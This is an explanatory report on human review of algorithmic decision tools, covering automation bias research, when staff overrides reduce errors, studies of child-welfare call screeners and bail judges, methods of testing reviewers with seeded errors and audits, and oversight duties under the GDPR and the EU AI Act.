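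Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This challenges many designers' hope that an explanation will let staff see bad reasoning and reject the output.

Sarah's case suggests why. A fluent rationale looks like evidence that the tool has considered the application, and reading it feels like checking the output. Testing the rationale against the application takes longer, so she only judges whether it sounds reasonable. People also seem to judge explanations by the wrong features. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that the features people trusted differed from those that predicted a correct answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more as an output becomes harder to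 verify.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested several formats for AI suggestions with tutors and lay people who made decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong and showed only its label, tutors gave the wrong answer 66% of the time and lay people 75.5%. A control group with no AI suggestions made fewer errors on the same questions than participants who received suggestions in any format. Highlighting the relevant passages did not notably change over-reliance. Tutors did significantly better than lay people when the AI gave a bare label or highlights, but not when it gave written reasoning alone. The reasoning may have persuaded tutors who would otherwise have answered correctly, though the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence for this.

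Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the maze unaided. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes this as a cost-benefit model, in which people check the advice when that seems easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

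The arithmetic shows how much the cost of checking matters:

time spent per error caught = time per check ÷ (share of outputs that are wrong × chance that a check finds the error)

Suppose, with invented figures, that one flag in 50 is wrong and that a caseworker who checks every flag catches four errors out of five. She spends more than five hours for every error she catches if each check takes five minutes, but about half an hour if each takes 30 seconds. With a full queue, she might reasonably give up checking in the first case and carry on in the second.

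One explanation of a red label can make a mistake much easier to spot than another explanation of the same label. "Declared income is well below wage records" gives the caseworker a reason, but she has to open the payslips and do the calculation herself to check it. She can see the mistake at once if the screen shows the payslip and the line that the software took for a monthly salary, next to the words "back pay".

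Later findings mostly agree with this account. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, and complete solutions reduced it further, presumably because they are easier to check step by step. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations reported relying more on the AI, and people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. These are correlations, and sceptical people may be more likely to open the evidence. Some participants did use explanations well, treating a logical fallacy as a sign that the AI's decision was unreliable.

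A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Vicente and Matute, found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Explanations should therefore not be treated as a general safeguard. This finding is compatible with Vasconcelos's result, because an average can combine easily checked explanations that help with persuasive ones that do harm.

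### Stated confidence and highlighting

A confidence display is meant to show staff which outputs need attention, which a general warning does not do. The software might attach a percentage to each output or highlight the doubtful parts, so that staff can spend their time where errors are most likely.

A confidence figure helps staff catch errors only if it is lower when the output is wrong. The figure is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the outputs marked "80%" turn out to be correct. The tool that misreads back wages may report high confidence, since it has read the number correctly and is wrong only about what the number means. A high percentage on that claim would discourage staff from making the one check that could catch the error.

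Experiments with highlighting have had mixed results. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* reports two online experiments with a search tool based on a language model. In the first, people relied too much on the model when it was wrong. In the second, colour-coded highlighting helped them detect these errors and made their decisions more accurate, without affecting the other outcomes. But in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, highlighting uncertainty changed reliance less than either of the other two interventions, and it worsened people's opinion of the advice.

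In another experiment, people looked for mistakes and omissions in AI-generated text. One group saw highlights marking correct passages, possible errors and omissions, a second saw highlights marking only possible errors and omissions, and a third saw none (Fortune, 2024). Full highlighting improved detection but made the task take longer. Highlighting only possible errors and omissions also led people to examine the text more carefully, and according to MIT Sloan it did not add much time.

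Marks for omissions deserve particular attention because most other measures do not address omission errors. The prompt "why might this flag be wrong?", for example, appears only on flagged claims. The results of this experiment show that people can use marks for omissions, but the tool was hypothetical, and real software would first have to detect its own omissions.

Staff cannot make up for a poor confidence display by relying on how certain they feel. Participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* reported a larger rise in confidence when they made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the model than when they made the right one.

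### Accountability for accuracy

If staff weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, an organisation can also encourage checking by raising the benefit. Spatola argues that explanations help more when people have a meaningful incentive to examine the output. Making caseworkers answerable for whether their decisions are correct might provide that incentive.

Evidence on whether accountability helps is thin and mixed. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) cites earlier findings that accountability makes people more engaged and less biased when they work with automation. In the flight simulations described earlier, however, the researchers' attempt to make pilots more accountable had no significant effect. The 2021 paper's own experiment had 40 participants, who shared a task with an AI system, which is quite different from reviewing a queue of flags.

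What staff are held accountable for probably matters more than how strongly management insists on it. A caseworker who must justify every override but never an acceptance has an incentive to accept the output. Holding staff accountable for accuracy requires someone to re-examine accepted outputs too, which takes experienced staff away from other work. Too much accountability can also lead caseworkers who fear blame for any mistake to recheck everything or pass every difficult claim to a senior colleague.

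### Lower caseloads and unaided practice

Staff need time for nearly every measure above. UK Government Communications lists adequate time for review as one of three conditions for effective human checks, along with relevant expertise and the authority to challenge the tool. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also includes time and resources among the organisational conditions for oversight. Both sources are frameworks, and neither tests how many more errors staff catch when they have fewer cases.

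Caseload probably makes some difference, but extra time alone may do little. The pathology staff described earlier made harmful switches just as often without a ten-second limit as with one. A caseworker who sees no reason to doubt a flag may accept it in one minute even if she has ten. A better reason to lower caseloads is to give staff time for other measures, such as judging some claims before they see the output.

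Regular work without the tool is meant to preserve the skills staff need to check its outputs. In an article about a study of misinformation detection, MIT Media Lab warns that quick answers may improve people's immediate performance while weakening their abilities. Systems that guide people through questions and step-by-step evaluation are more likely to support independent judgement, but may be slower.

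Practice of this kind can also reinforce the tool's mistakes. After the 60 pictures with AI advice, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* had participants classify 25 more without it. In experiment 3, people who had used the AI without a warning got 24% of the relevant pictures wrong, compared with 6% of people who had never had its help, apparently because they had learned the AI's error. Those who had read the warning got 15% wrong, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups.

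A caseworker who has spent months accepting the software's reading of back wages might repeat that reading when she works a day without the software. Practice claims should have known answers, and someone should go through her mistakes with her afterwards. Otherwise the office loses a day of faster work and its staff may gain little skill.

### The measures compared

The ratings below show how strong the evidence is that a measure changes how often people accept wrong outputs. A weak rating means the research is thin or indirect, not that the measure has been shown to fail.

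| Measure | Strength of evidence | Effect on wrong acceptances | Effect on right acceptances | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and general training | Moderate for warnings, weak for training | Ranges from a large reduction to almost none | No visible loss on an easy task; unclear on hard ones | Minutes for a warning, hours for a course |
| Practice on actual failures | Weak and indirect | Probably fewer | May also fall if staff become too distrustful | Hours, repeated after major updates |
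| Judging the case first | Moderate | Usually fewer, unless person and system make the same mistake | May fall if staff defend a wrong first answer | High, because staff do the task by hand |
| Delays, prompts and withheld answers | Moderate but inconsistent | Fewer in some studies, unchanged in others | Unclear | Low for a short delay, higher for a withheld answer |
| Explanations | Strong that they are no general safeguard | Fewer if checking is easier than the task; otherwise unchanged or more | Often more | Depends on how easily staff can check them |
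| Stated confidence and highlighting | Moderate but inconsistent | Fewer in some experiments, little change in another | Unclear | Low to moderate |
| Accountability for accuracy | Weak and mixed | Uncertain | Unclear; fear of blame could affect it either way | Moderate, because someone must re-examine accepted outputs |
| Lower caseloads and unaided practice | Very weak | Plausibly fewer | Unclear | High |

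## Do staff overrides improve decisions, and how can an organisation tell?

Suppose two teams in a benefits office each review the same 1,000 recommendations from a tool, 100 of which are wrong. Each team rejects 75 of the 1,000, but not the same 75.

| | No review | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 45 | 15 |
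| Agreement rate | 100% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Wrong recommendations that stand | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| New errors from rejecting right recommendations | 0 | 45 | 15 |
| Final errors | 100 | 115 | 55 |

Team A leaves the office with more errors than it would have had with no reviewers, while team B removes nearly half of the errors. A manager who sees only the agreement rate cannot tell the teams apart. Real agreement rates have the same limitation. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That is a reason to look further, but it does not show whether anyone was helped in the few cases where officers departed from the recommendations.

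### When review removes errors

Let e be the tool's error rate, d the detection rate and f the false override rate. For N cases:

errors without review = N × e

errors after review = N × [e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f]

The part with (1 − d) counts wrong outputs that reviewers let through, and the part with f counts right outputs that they replace with a wrong decision. Subtracting one line from the other shows that review removes errors only if

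e × d > (1 − e) × f

Team A's reviewing does harm, because e × d (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03) is less than (1 − e) × f (0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045). Team B's reviewing helps, because the same figures are 0.06 and 0.015.

Overrides improve decisions only if more than half of them are right. Team A is right in 30 of its 75 overrides (40%) and team B in 60 of 75 (80%). Reviewers who override at random reject right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so they help only if the tool is wrong more than half the time.

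A better tool makes the condition harder to meet. When one output in ten is wrong, d has to be more than nine times f. When one in 50 is wrong, d has to be more than 49 times f, so a team that catches half of the wrong outputs can meet the condition only if it rejects no more than about 1% of the right ones. A team can also meet the condition without being thorough. A reviewer who makes only one override in a year, and makes it correctly, meets the condition but may have missed hundreds of errors.

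The rule assumes that each case has only two possible decisions, such as "pay" and "withhold", so rejecting a wrong output always produces the right decision. This assumption fails when staff decide amounts. The caseworker who saw an income of £1,500 on the screen and settled on £1,200 rejected a wrong output but still got the income wrong, because the claimant earned £900. For amounts, an office should count an override towards d only if the final decision is right.

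The rule also treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. If they are not, each side needs a weight:

e × d × (harm of letting a wrong output stand) > (1 − e) × f × (harm of rejecting a right one)

If letting a wrong recommendation stand does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, team A prevents 150 units of harm and causes 45, so its reviews are worthwhile even though they increase the number of errors. If rejecting a right recommendation does five times as much harm as letting a wrong one stand, team B prevents 60 units and causes 75, and the office would be better off without its reviewers. An office should set these weights before it sees the results, so that it can't choose the ones that make its reviewers look good.

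### Call screeners who noticed a fault

Some of the best evidence that staff can catch a tool's errors in real work comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores calls about possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Call workers use the score, the call itself and the county's records to decide whether to send someone to investigate. Some high-risk calls carry a "mandatory screen-in" label, which workers need a supervisor's approval to override. The county later discovered that faulty database queries had fed zeros into the calculation, so workers had seen some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did, using 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

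Workers investigated 66% of the calls that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score understated the risk and around 30% of the rest. Later events suggest that the workers were right, since social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the investigated calls with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others in the same band.

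The results were weaker for scores that were too high. Below the top band, workers treated inflated scores much like accurate ones, and even in the top band they followed most of the mistaken labels.

Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of the mistaken ones, so their overrides were better than random, but this does not show that they reduced errors. More than half of the overrides could have corrected a mistaken label only if about 40% or more of the labels were mistaken, and De-Arteaga and colleagues report that most displayed scores were right or nearly right. However, overriding a correctly calculated label is not necessarily an error. The score covers only one consideration, and a worker may know, for instance, that the county has recently investigated the same family. Without an independent judgement of each case, nobody can say how many of the overrides of correctly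 calculated labels were sound.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest reasons why the workers did so well. They could still open the county's records, which held the correct values even while the tool was reading zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so newer staff might not notice the same fault. The tool gave a score with no explanation. Showing the inputs might have exposed the zeros, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the records. The study was retrospective, so it could not test any of these explanations.

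### Judges who overrode bail recommendations

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found a much less favourable result in a study of 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large American city. The city's tool scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override its recommendations for any reason. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

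Judging these overrides is difficult because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues studied a court whose rota assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show roughly how often such defendants commit misconduct when released. The researchers used this to estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if the tool alone had released the same share of defendants as each judge. Holding the release rate fixed keeps a judge from looking inaccurate merely for being lenient.

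On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the tool. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random.

The 90% figure is a share of judges, not of overrides, and it measures accuracy in predicting misconduct. It does not mean that nine in ten overrides were wrong or added bias.

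The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Override rates would therefore not have identified them, just as the 92.5% agreement rate does not distinguish team A from team B. The two groups of judges differed in how they used information that the tool did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. Their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points after they had heard a case in which a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, according to a chart in NBER's summary of the paper, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

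Two features of this court limit how far the result applies to other settings. The law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which a statistical tool is well placed to predict. The judges also usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasted under five minutes and they rarely asked the defendant anything, so they had less to add than a caseworker who can phone the claimant.

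The call screeners and the judges also faced different kinds of error. The screeners could see the correct values for their tool's corrupted inputs, while the judges were trying to predict people's behaviour better than a tool that was working as intended. Staff are probably more useful for catching bad inputs and missing facts than for improving on a tool's forecasts, though two studies from different institutions aren't enough to establish this.

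### Overrides that follow other pressures

Some research suggests that staff change how often they override for reasons largely unrelated to whether the tool is right. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour then returned to normal, and misconduct barely changed. Albright (2023) found that lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. The study also found that judges differed in how closely they followed these recommendations, and that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge, who can point to it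 afterwards. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, also reports that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same.

Employers' interests can have a similar effect. The EDPS describes experiments by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers like these would not correct a discriminatory tool even if they were free to override it.

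Older laboratory research agrees with the bail study. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI on their own. That fits the rule above, since reviewers have more to correct when a tool makes many errors. The experiments used older tools, and the rule implies that reviewers will find it harder to help as tools improve.

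### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Many governments allow an algorithm to influence serious decisions on condition that a person oversees it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and argues that this condition gives little protection. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None required anyone to test before launch whether staff could oversee the tool.

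Green argues that agencies adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to decide when its predictions are wrong, which he considers harder than predicting unaided. He cites London police officers who judged three times as many of a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. He says an agency that trusts a tool so little that it expects staff to override it regularly should improve the tool or stop using it.

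Green adds that a reviewer who cannot catch errors does harm, because her presence reassures the public and shifts blame to staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the staff who had used it. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Some of Green's objections are not about accuracy. A surveillance tool that violates people's rights would still violate them if staff corrected all its errors, and good reviewing would make the tool harder to oppose.

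Green proposes replacing human oversight as the main safeguard with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. The case for using one weakens as the decision requires more discretion and as the algorithm becomes less trustworthy. If staff are to work with the algorithm, the agency would also have to show by experiment that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

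The child-welfare study is an obvious objection to Green's claim that people cannot do this work, but Green mentions it only in passing. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude from it nearly the opposite of Green's view, that organisations should give staff the autonomy to contradict the tool. Angelova and colleagues argue in effect that no single policy suits everyone, because a skilled minority improves on the tool. They suggest learning from the best reviewers and, where that fails, constraining the weakest.

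The EDPS accepts much of Green's argument but wants public evaluation before launch as well as human reviewers, and bans on systems that break the law. It also describes Laux's (2023) proposal for "institutionalised distrust", in which organisations design oversight on the assumption that reviewers will sometimes be biased or wrong. They would rotate supervisory roles, have several people share decisions, publish tests of how well oversight works, and let affected people go to court. Laux concedes that this would not guarantee a safe system, and the EDPS notes a study suggesting that it may fail where the organisation's norms are biased.

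Green's general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong, but these replies don't weaken his demand for evidence. Nobody could have predicted the judges' results from the call screeners', so an agency can't assume from research elsewhere that its own staff's overrides will improve decisions. Staff also change how they use a tool over time, so testing before launch is not enough. Green asks agencies to keep monitoring overrides after launch, including for racial disparities.

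### Checklists and tests

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether organisations provide it. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm, for example, that staff have been trained and told about automation bias and that the system has a stop button. The other is an empirical test of whether staff detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

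Team A could pass the checklist, since its members may have had the same training and the same buttons as team B. But empirical tests need people who can design and interpret them, results from one office may not hold in another, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests after software updates or staff changes. Some requirements also have no agreed right answer to test against, since people define fairness in incompatible ways. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running a test where a checklist gives no clear result. Their short position paper includes no experiment, but it identifies a real danger. Without a testable standard, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

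### Seeded errors

Airport security uses seeding, in which an organisation places known errors among real work. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional threats at unpredictable intervals while staff screen X-ray images, and immediately tells them whether they caught or missed each one. This measures how well staff detect threats and keeps them attentive.

A benefits office could build seeds from closed claims with known answers. It might take a claim with back pay, attach the red label that the software would wrongly produce, and put it in the queue. Some seeds should have no label where one belongs, to test for omission errors. The office also needs seeds with correct outputs, because otherwise a team that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

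A test with few seeded errors can rule out only relatively high miss rates, even if reviewers catch every error. If reviewers miss a share m of seeded errors, the chance that they miss none out of n is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5% and 60 seeded errors, that chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Catching all 60 therefore rules out miss rates above about 5% by the usual 95% standard, but it does not rule out lower rates.

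| Seeded errors, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A useful approximation is 3 ÷ n, which works well for 30 seeds or more. If reviewers miss some seeds, the uncertainty is even wider. A team that catches 36 of 60 has a measured detection rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 47% to 72%. The office could not tell whether a new training course had improved the rate by a few percentage points.

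The results are even weaker evidence about individuals. Sharing 60 seeds among 12 caseworkers gives each of them five, and a caseworker who misses one error in three has a 13% chance of catching all five. The bail study suggests that individuals can differ widely, so a team with a good average may still include someone who catches very few errors. An office that wants to assess individuals has to collect results from seeds over many months.

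An organisation that tests staff by planting errors in the queue cannot simply add more of them, because frequent errors will make staff more watchful than usual. If a team handles 200 claims a day and one in 100 contains a planted error, the organisation will have 60 results after 30 working days. The planted errors also have to resemble the tool's real mistakes. Crude errors are easy to invent, but they will make the measured detection rate too high.

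### Blind second decisions and audits

An office can also measure detection on real claims by having a second caseworker decide a random sample of them without seeing the tool's output or the first caseworker's decision. The EDPS calls this the parallel form of the "four-eyes principle". In the sequential form, one person checks another's decision and may anchor on it. The pairs in Skitka's flight simulator did no better than people working alone, but they were not making separate judgements.

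Where the two caseworkers and the tool do not all agree, a senior colleague or small panel can decide the right answer, ideally without knowing who gave each answer. The office can then estimate e, d and f for its own staff and claims. It should also send the reviewers some cases where all three agreed, because two caseworkers who learned from the same guidance may make the same mistake as the tool.

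The drawback is the amount of work: if 2% of outputs are wrong, the office needs about 3,000 second decisions to find 60 wrong outputs. The main advantage of seeds is that they supply those 60 directly.

Audits of past decisions are a compromise, provided that auditors check accepted outputs as well as overridden ones. Under the equal-costs rule, reviewers do more good than harm if more than half of their overrides were right, so auditors can test this by looking at overrides alone. They need to check accepted outputs to find out how many errors remain.

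Suppose auditors re-examine all 75 of team A's overrides and a random 100 of the 925 outputs it accepted. They find 30 overrides were right and eight of the accepted outputs were wrong. Eight per cent of 925 is 74, so the tool made an estimated 104 errors. Team A caught 30 of them, a detection rate of 29%. That is close to the true 30%, but partly by luck. With eight errors in a sample of 100, the real share could plausibly lie between about 4% and 15%, which would put the detection rate between just under 20% and nearly 50%. The finding about the overrides is much more certain because the auditors examined all of them.

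A simple random sample may contain few people from a small group for whom the tool works badly. The EDPS therefore recommends sampling that represents different groups and includes more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Auditors then have to weight the results so that the oversampled cases don't distort the average. The EDPS also points out that sampling finds errors after they have taken effect and doesn't help people whose cases aren't in the sample.

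For some decisions, case files don't contain the right answer because it depends on something that never happened. A lender, for example, does not learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. When Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a tool, simple bounds put the share of judges who did worse than the tool anywhere between 0% and 98%, depending on what they assumed about detained defendants. They could narrow this range only because the court's rota assigned cases to judges almost at random. An organisation that assigns cases to its reviewers at random can at least compare their results fairly. If it gives the hardest cases to its most experienced staff, it may conclude that they are its worst.

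### Review times

Most case-management software already records when a reviewer opened a case and when she decided it. Very short times are informative, because a caseworker who accepts a red label four seconds after opening the claim has not read three payslips. Long times show much less, because she may have gone to lunch, or read everything and deferred to the software anyway.

Review times are best used to choose which decisions to audit. If managers set a minimum review time as a target, staff can meet it by leaving the case open on screen. The office should also compare review times with caseload before it blames anyone. If everyone's reviews get shorter on Fridays, a heavy caseload is a more likely cause than individual staff.

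### The ethics of seeding live cases

De-Arteaga and colleagues could study wrong scores in child-welfare work only because a fault had produced them. They say a randomised field trial of the same question would have been unethical because it would have meant deliberately showing call workers false scores for real children. The same objection applies to testing caseworkers by putting a false red label on a real claimant's file, since a caseworker who missed the error would withhold that person's rent money.

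Seeds should therefore be fictional or closed cases that look live to the reviewer, and the software should stop her decision from taking effect. The office also has to prevent action outside the software, because a caseworker who thinks a seeded claim is real may phone a landlord or report a suspected fraud, and a child-welfare worker may send a colleague to a real address. Where staff act that quickly, a separate training session is safer, although people who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully. Even harmless seeds delay real claims, which is another reason to use few of them. If the office builds seeds from old claims, it should remove or change identifying details.

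Staff should know that the queue contains seeds and what managers will do with the results, but not which cases are seeds. If a missed seed can count against a caseworker, she has a reason to reject anything that looks slightly odd, and her false override rate will rise. Managers can avoid most of this by pooling results and giving feedback privately. If a caseworker keeps missing errors, the office should retrain her, then test her again with enough seeds to be fair to her. Someone also has to remove the seeds from the office's statistics and from any data the provider uses to update the tool, or the planted errors will end up in the next version.

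## When does the law count a human check as real?

A human check can have two roles in law. Some laws restrict decisions that software takes alone, and those restrictions do not apply when a person is involved. Other laws require human oversight of certain systems. Our caseworker's review of a red label may serve both roles, but the legal tests differ, so an organisation can pass one and fail the other.

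### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read this right as a prohibition with three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person consents.

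Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by paying somebody to click on every output. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU made that much harder, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a debt and supplies the score to lenders. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the lender took the decision. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision. According to a Dutch government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, the outcome of the person's application must depend mainly on the automated score. If it does, Article 22 applies even when a human takes the final decision.

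According to Laux and Ruschemeier, this holds even if the person has both the formal and the substantive power to decide otherwise. So the benefits office cannot rely on its caseworker being allowed to reject a red label. If red labels lead to withheld payments regardless of what is in the folder, the label is probably the decision. What the caseworker does when a payslip contradicts the label is better evidence of this than a high agreement rate.

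The ruling leaves two problems, which Laux and Ruschemeier also identify. Nobody has settled exactly how much a person must contribute, and an outsider can hardly ever prove who really took a decision. The Dutch data protection authority has tried to address the first problem. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the authority's July 2025 guidance requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, not just those the algorithm used. Under that standard, a caseworker who reads the label and the wage records behind it must also consider the landlord's letter and the note of the phone call.

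### Oversight as a duty under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives a human check the second role. It imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, a class that includes many tools for employment, education, credit assessment and public services. An organisation cannot take a system out of this class by adding a human reviewer. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* explains that, under the Commission's draft, this is because human involvement does not change what a system is for or where an organisation uses it.

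The duties do not apply yet. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it. The National Law Review reports that the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, such as medical devices. The GDPR already applies, so a deployer that waits until 2027 to review its human checks may be breaking Article 22 in the meantime.

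Article 14 applies mainly to providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Article 14(4) lists five things that a system must enable its overseers to do. The middle column follows the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, and the right-hand column applies it to the benefits office.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | In the benefits office |
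|---|---|---|
| (a) | Properly understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and faults | Know that the tool can mistake back pay for salary, and notice if red labels suddenly double |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely or over-rely on outputs automatically, which the Act names as automation bias | Remember that she may be accepting labels without checking them |
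| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "high risk" means likely fraud or only a mismatch between two records |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve a claim despite the label |
| (e) | Intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state | Stop the flagging without leaving payments half processed |

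All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". They describe what people must be able to do, and none sets a detection rate. If a provider supplied a well-designed override button that caseworkers never used, points (d) and (e) alone would give little ground for complaint.

Article 14(3) lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority must separately verify it. This is more demanding than a second signature from a colleague who has seen the first person's answer. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even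 though people in those fields can lose their liberty because of a wrong match.

Under Article 26(2), set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer's main duty is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A new caseworker who cannot work out a monthly income from three payslips lacks competence, and one who has never seen the tool make a mistake lacks training. One who needs a manager's permission to release a payment may lack authority. Support presumably includes enough time to open the folder, though the provision does not say so.

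The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk, but leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. The draft is also non-binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Article 6(3) leaves a gap by letting a provider declare that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. No authority reviews this declaration before launch. One ground for it is that the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can make such a tool decisive whatever the provider intended. The gap is narrower for tools that score people, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles individuals.

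### Why "remain aware" is a weak duty

Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found almost nothing in the legislative history to explain why Parliament and the member states chose only this one.

A provider must enable staff to "remain aware" of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify. On that reading, a paragraph in the manual would be enough. The experiments described earlier suggest that a deployer cannot count on such a warning to reduce errors.

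Another weakness is that the duty falls only on providers, who control the screen and the instructions. It should also cover deployers, who control workload, training and what they hold staff accountable for, all of which researchers link to automation bias. Yet Article 26 never mentions the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that the "training" and "support" a deployer owes its staff include measures against automation bias. They call this reading plausible, but no court has ruled on it yet.

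Enforcement would be difficult even then. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision is rarely enough to prove that bias caused it. The caseworker who accepted the wrong label may have been biased, tired or unlucky. Proof would normally require many decisions or an experiment that recreates the working conditions, which Laux and Ruschemeier expect to be too expensive for most disputes. They think expert testimony is more realistic. A psychologist could examine what staff had learned about the bias, or check time stamps for reviews too short to be genuine. Some of this evidence should exist, because Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

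An expert also needs to know what the right decision would have been, and people sometimes disagree about that. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring. A provider treats its tool as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's measure. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a deployer who looks at the applications may reasonably conclude that the selection was fair. If the reviewer lets the selection stand, nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether she over-relied on the tool.

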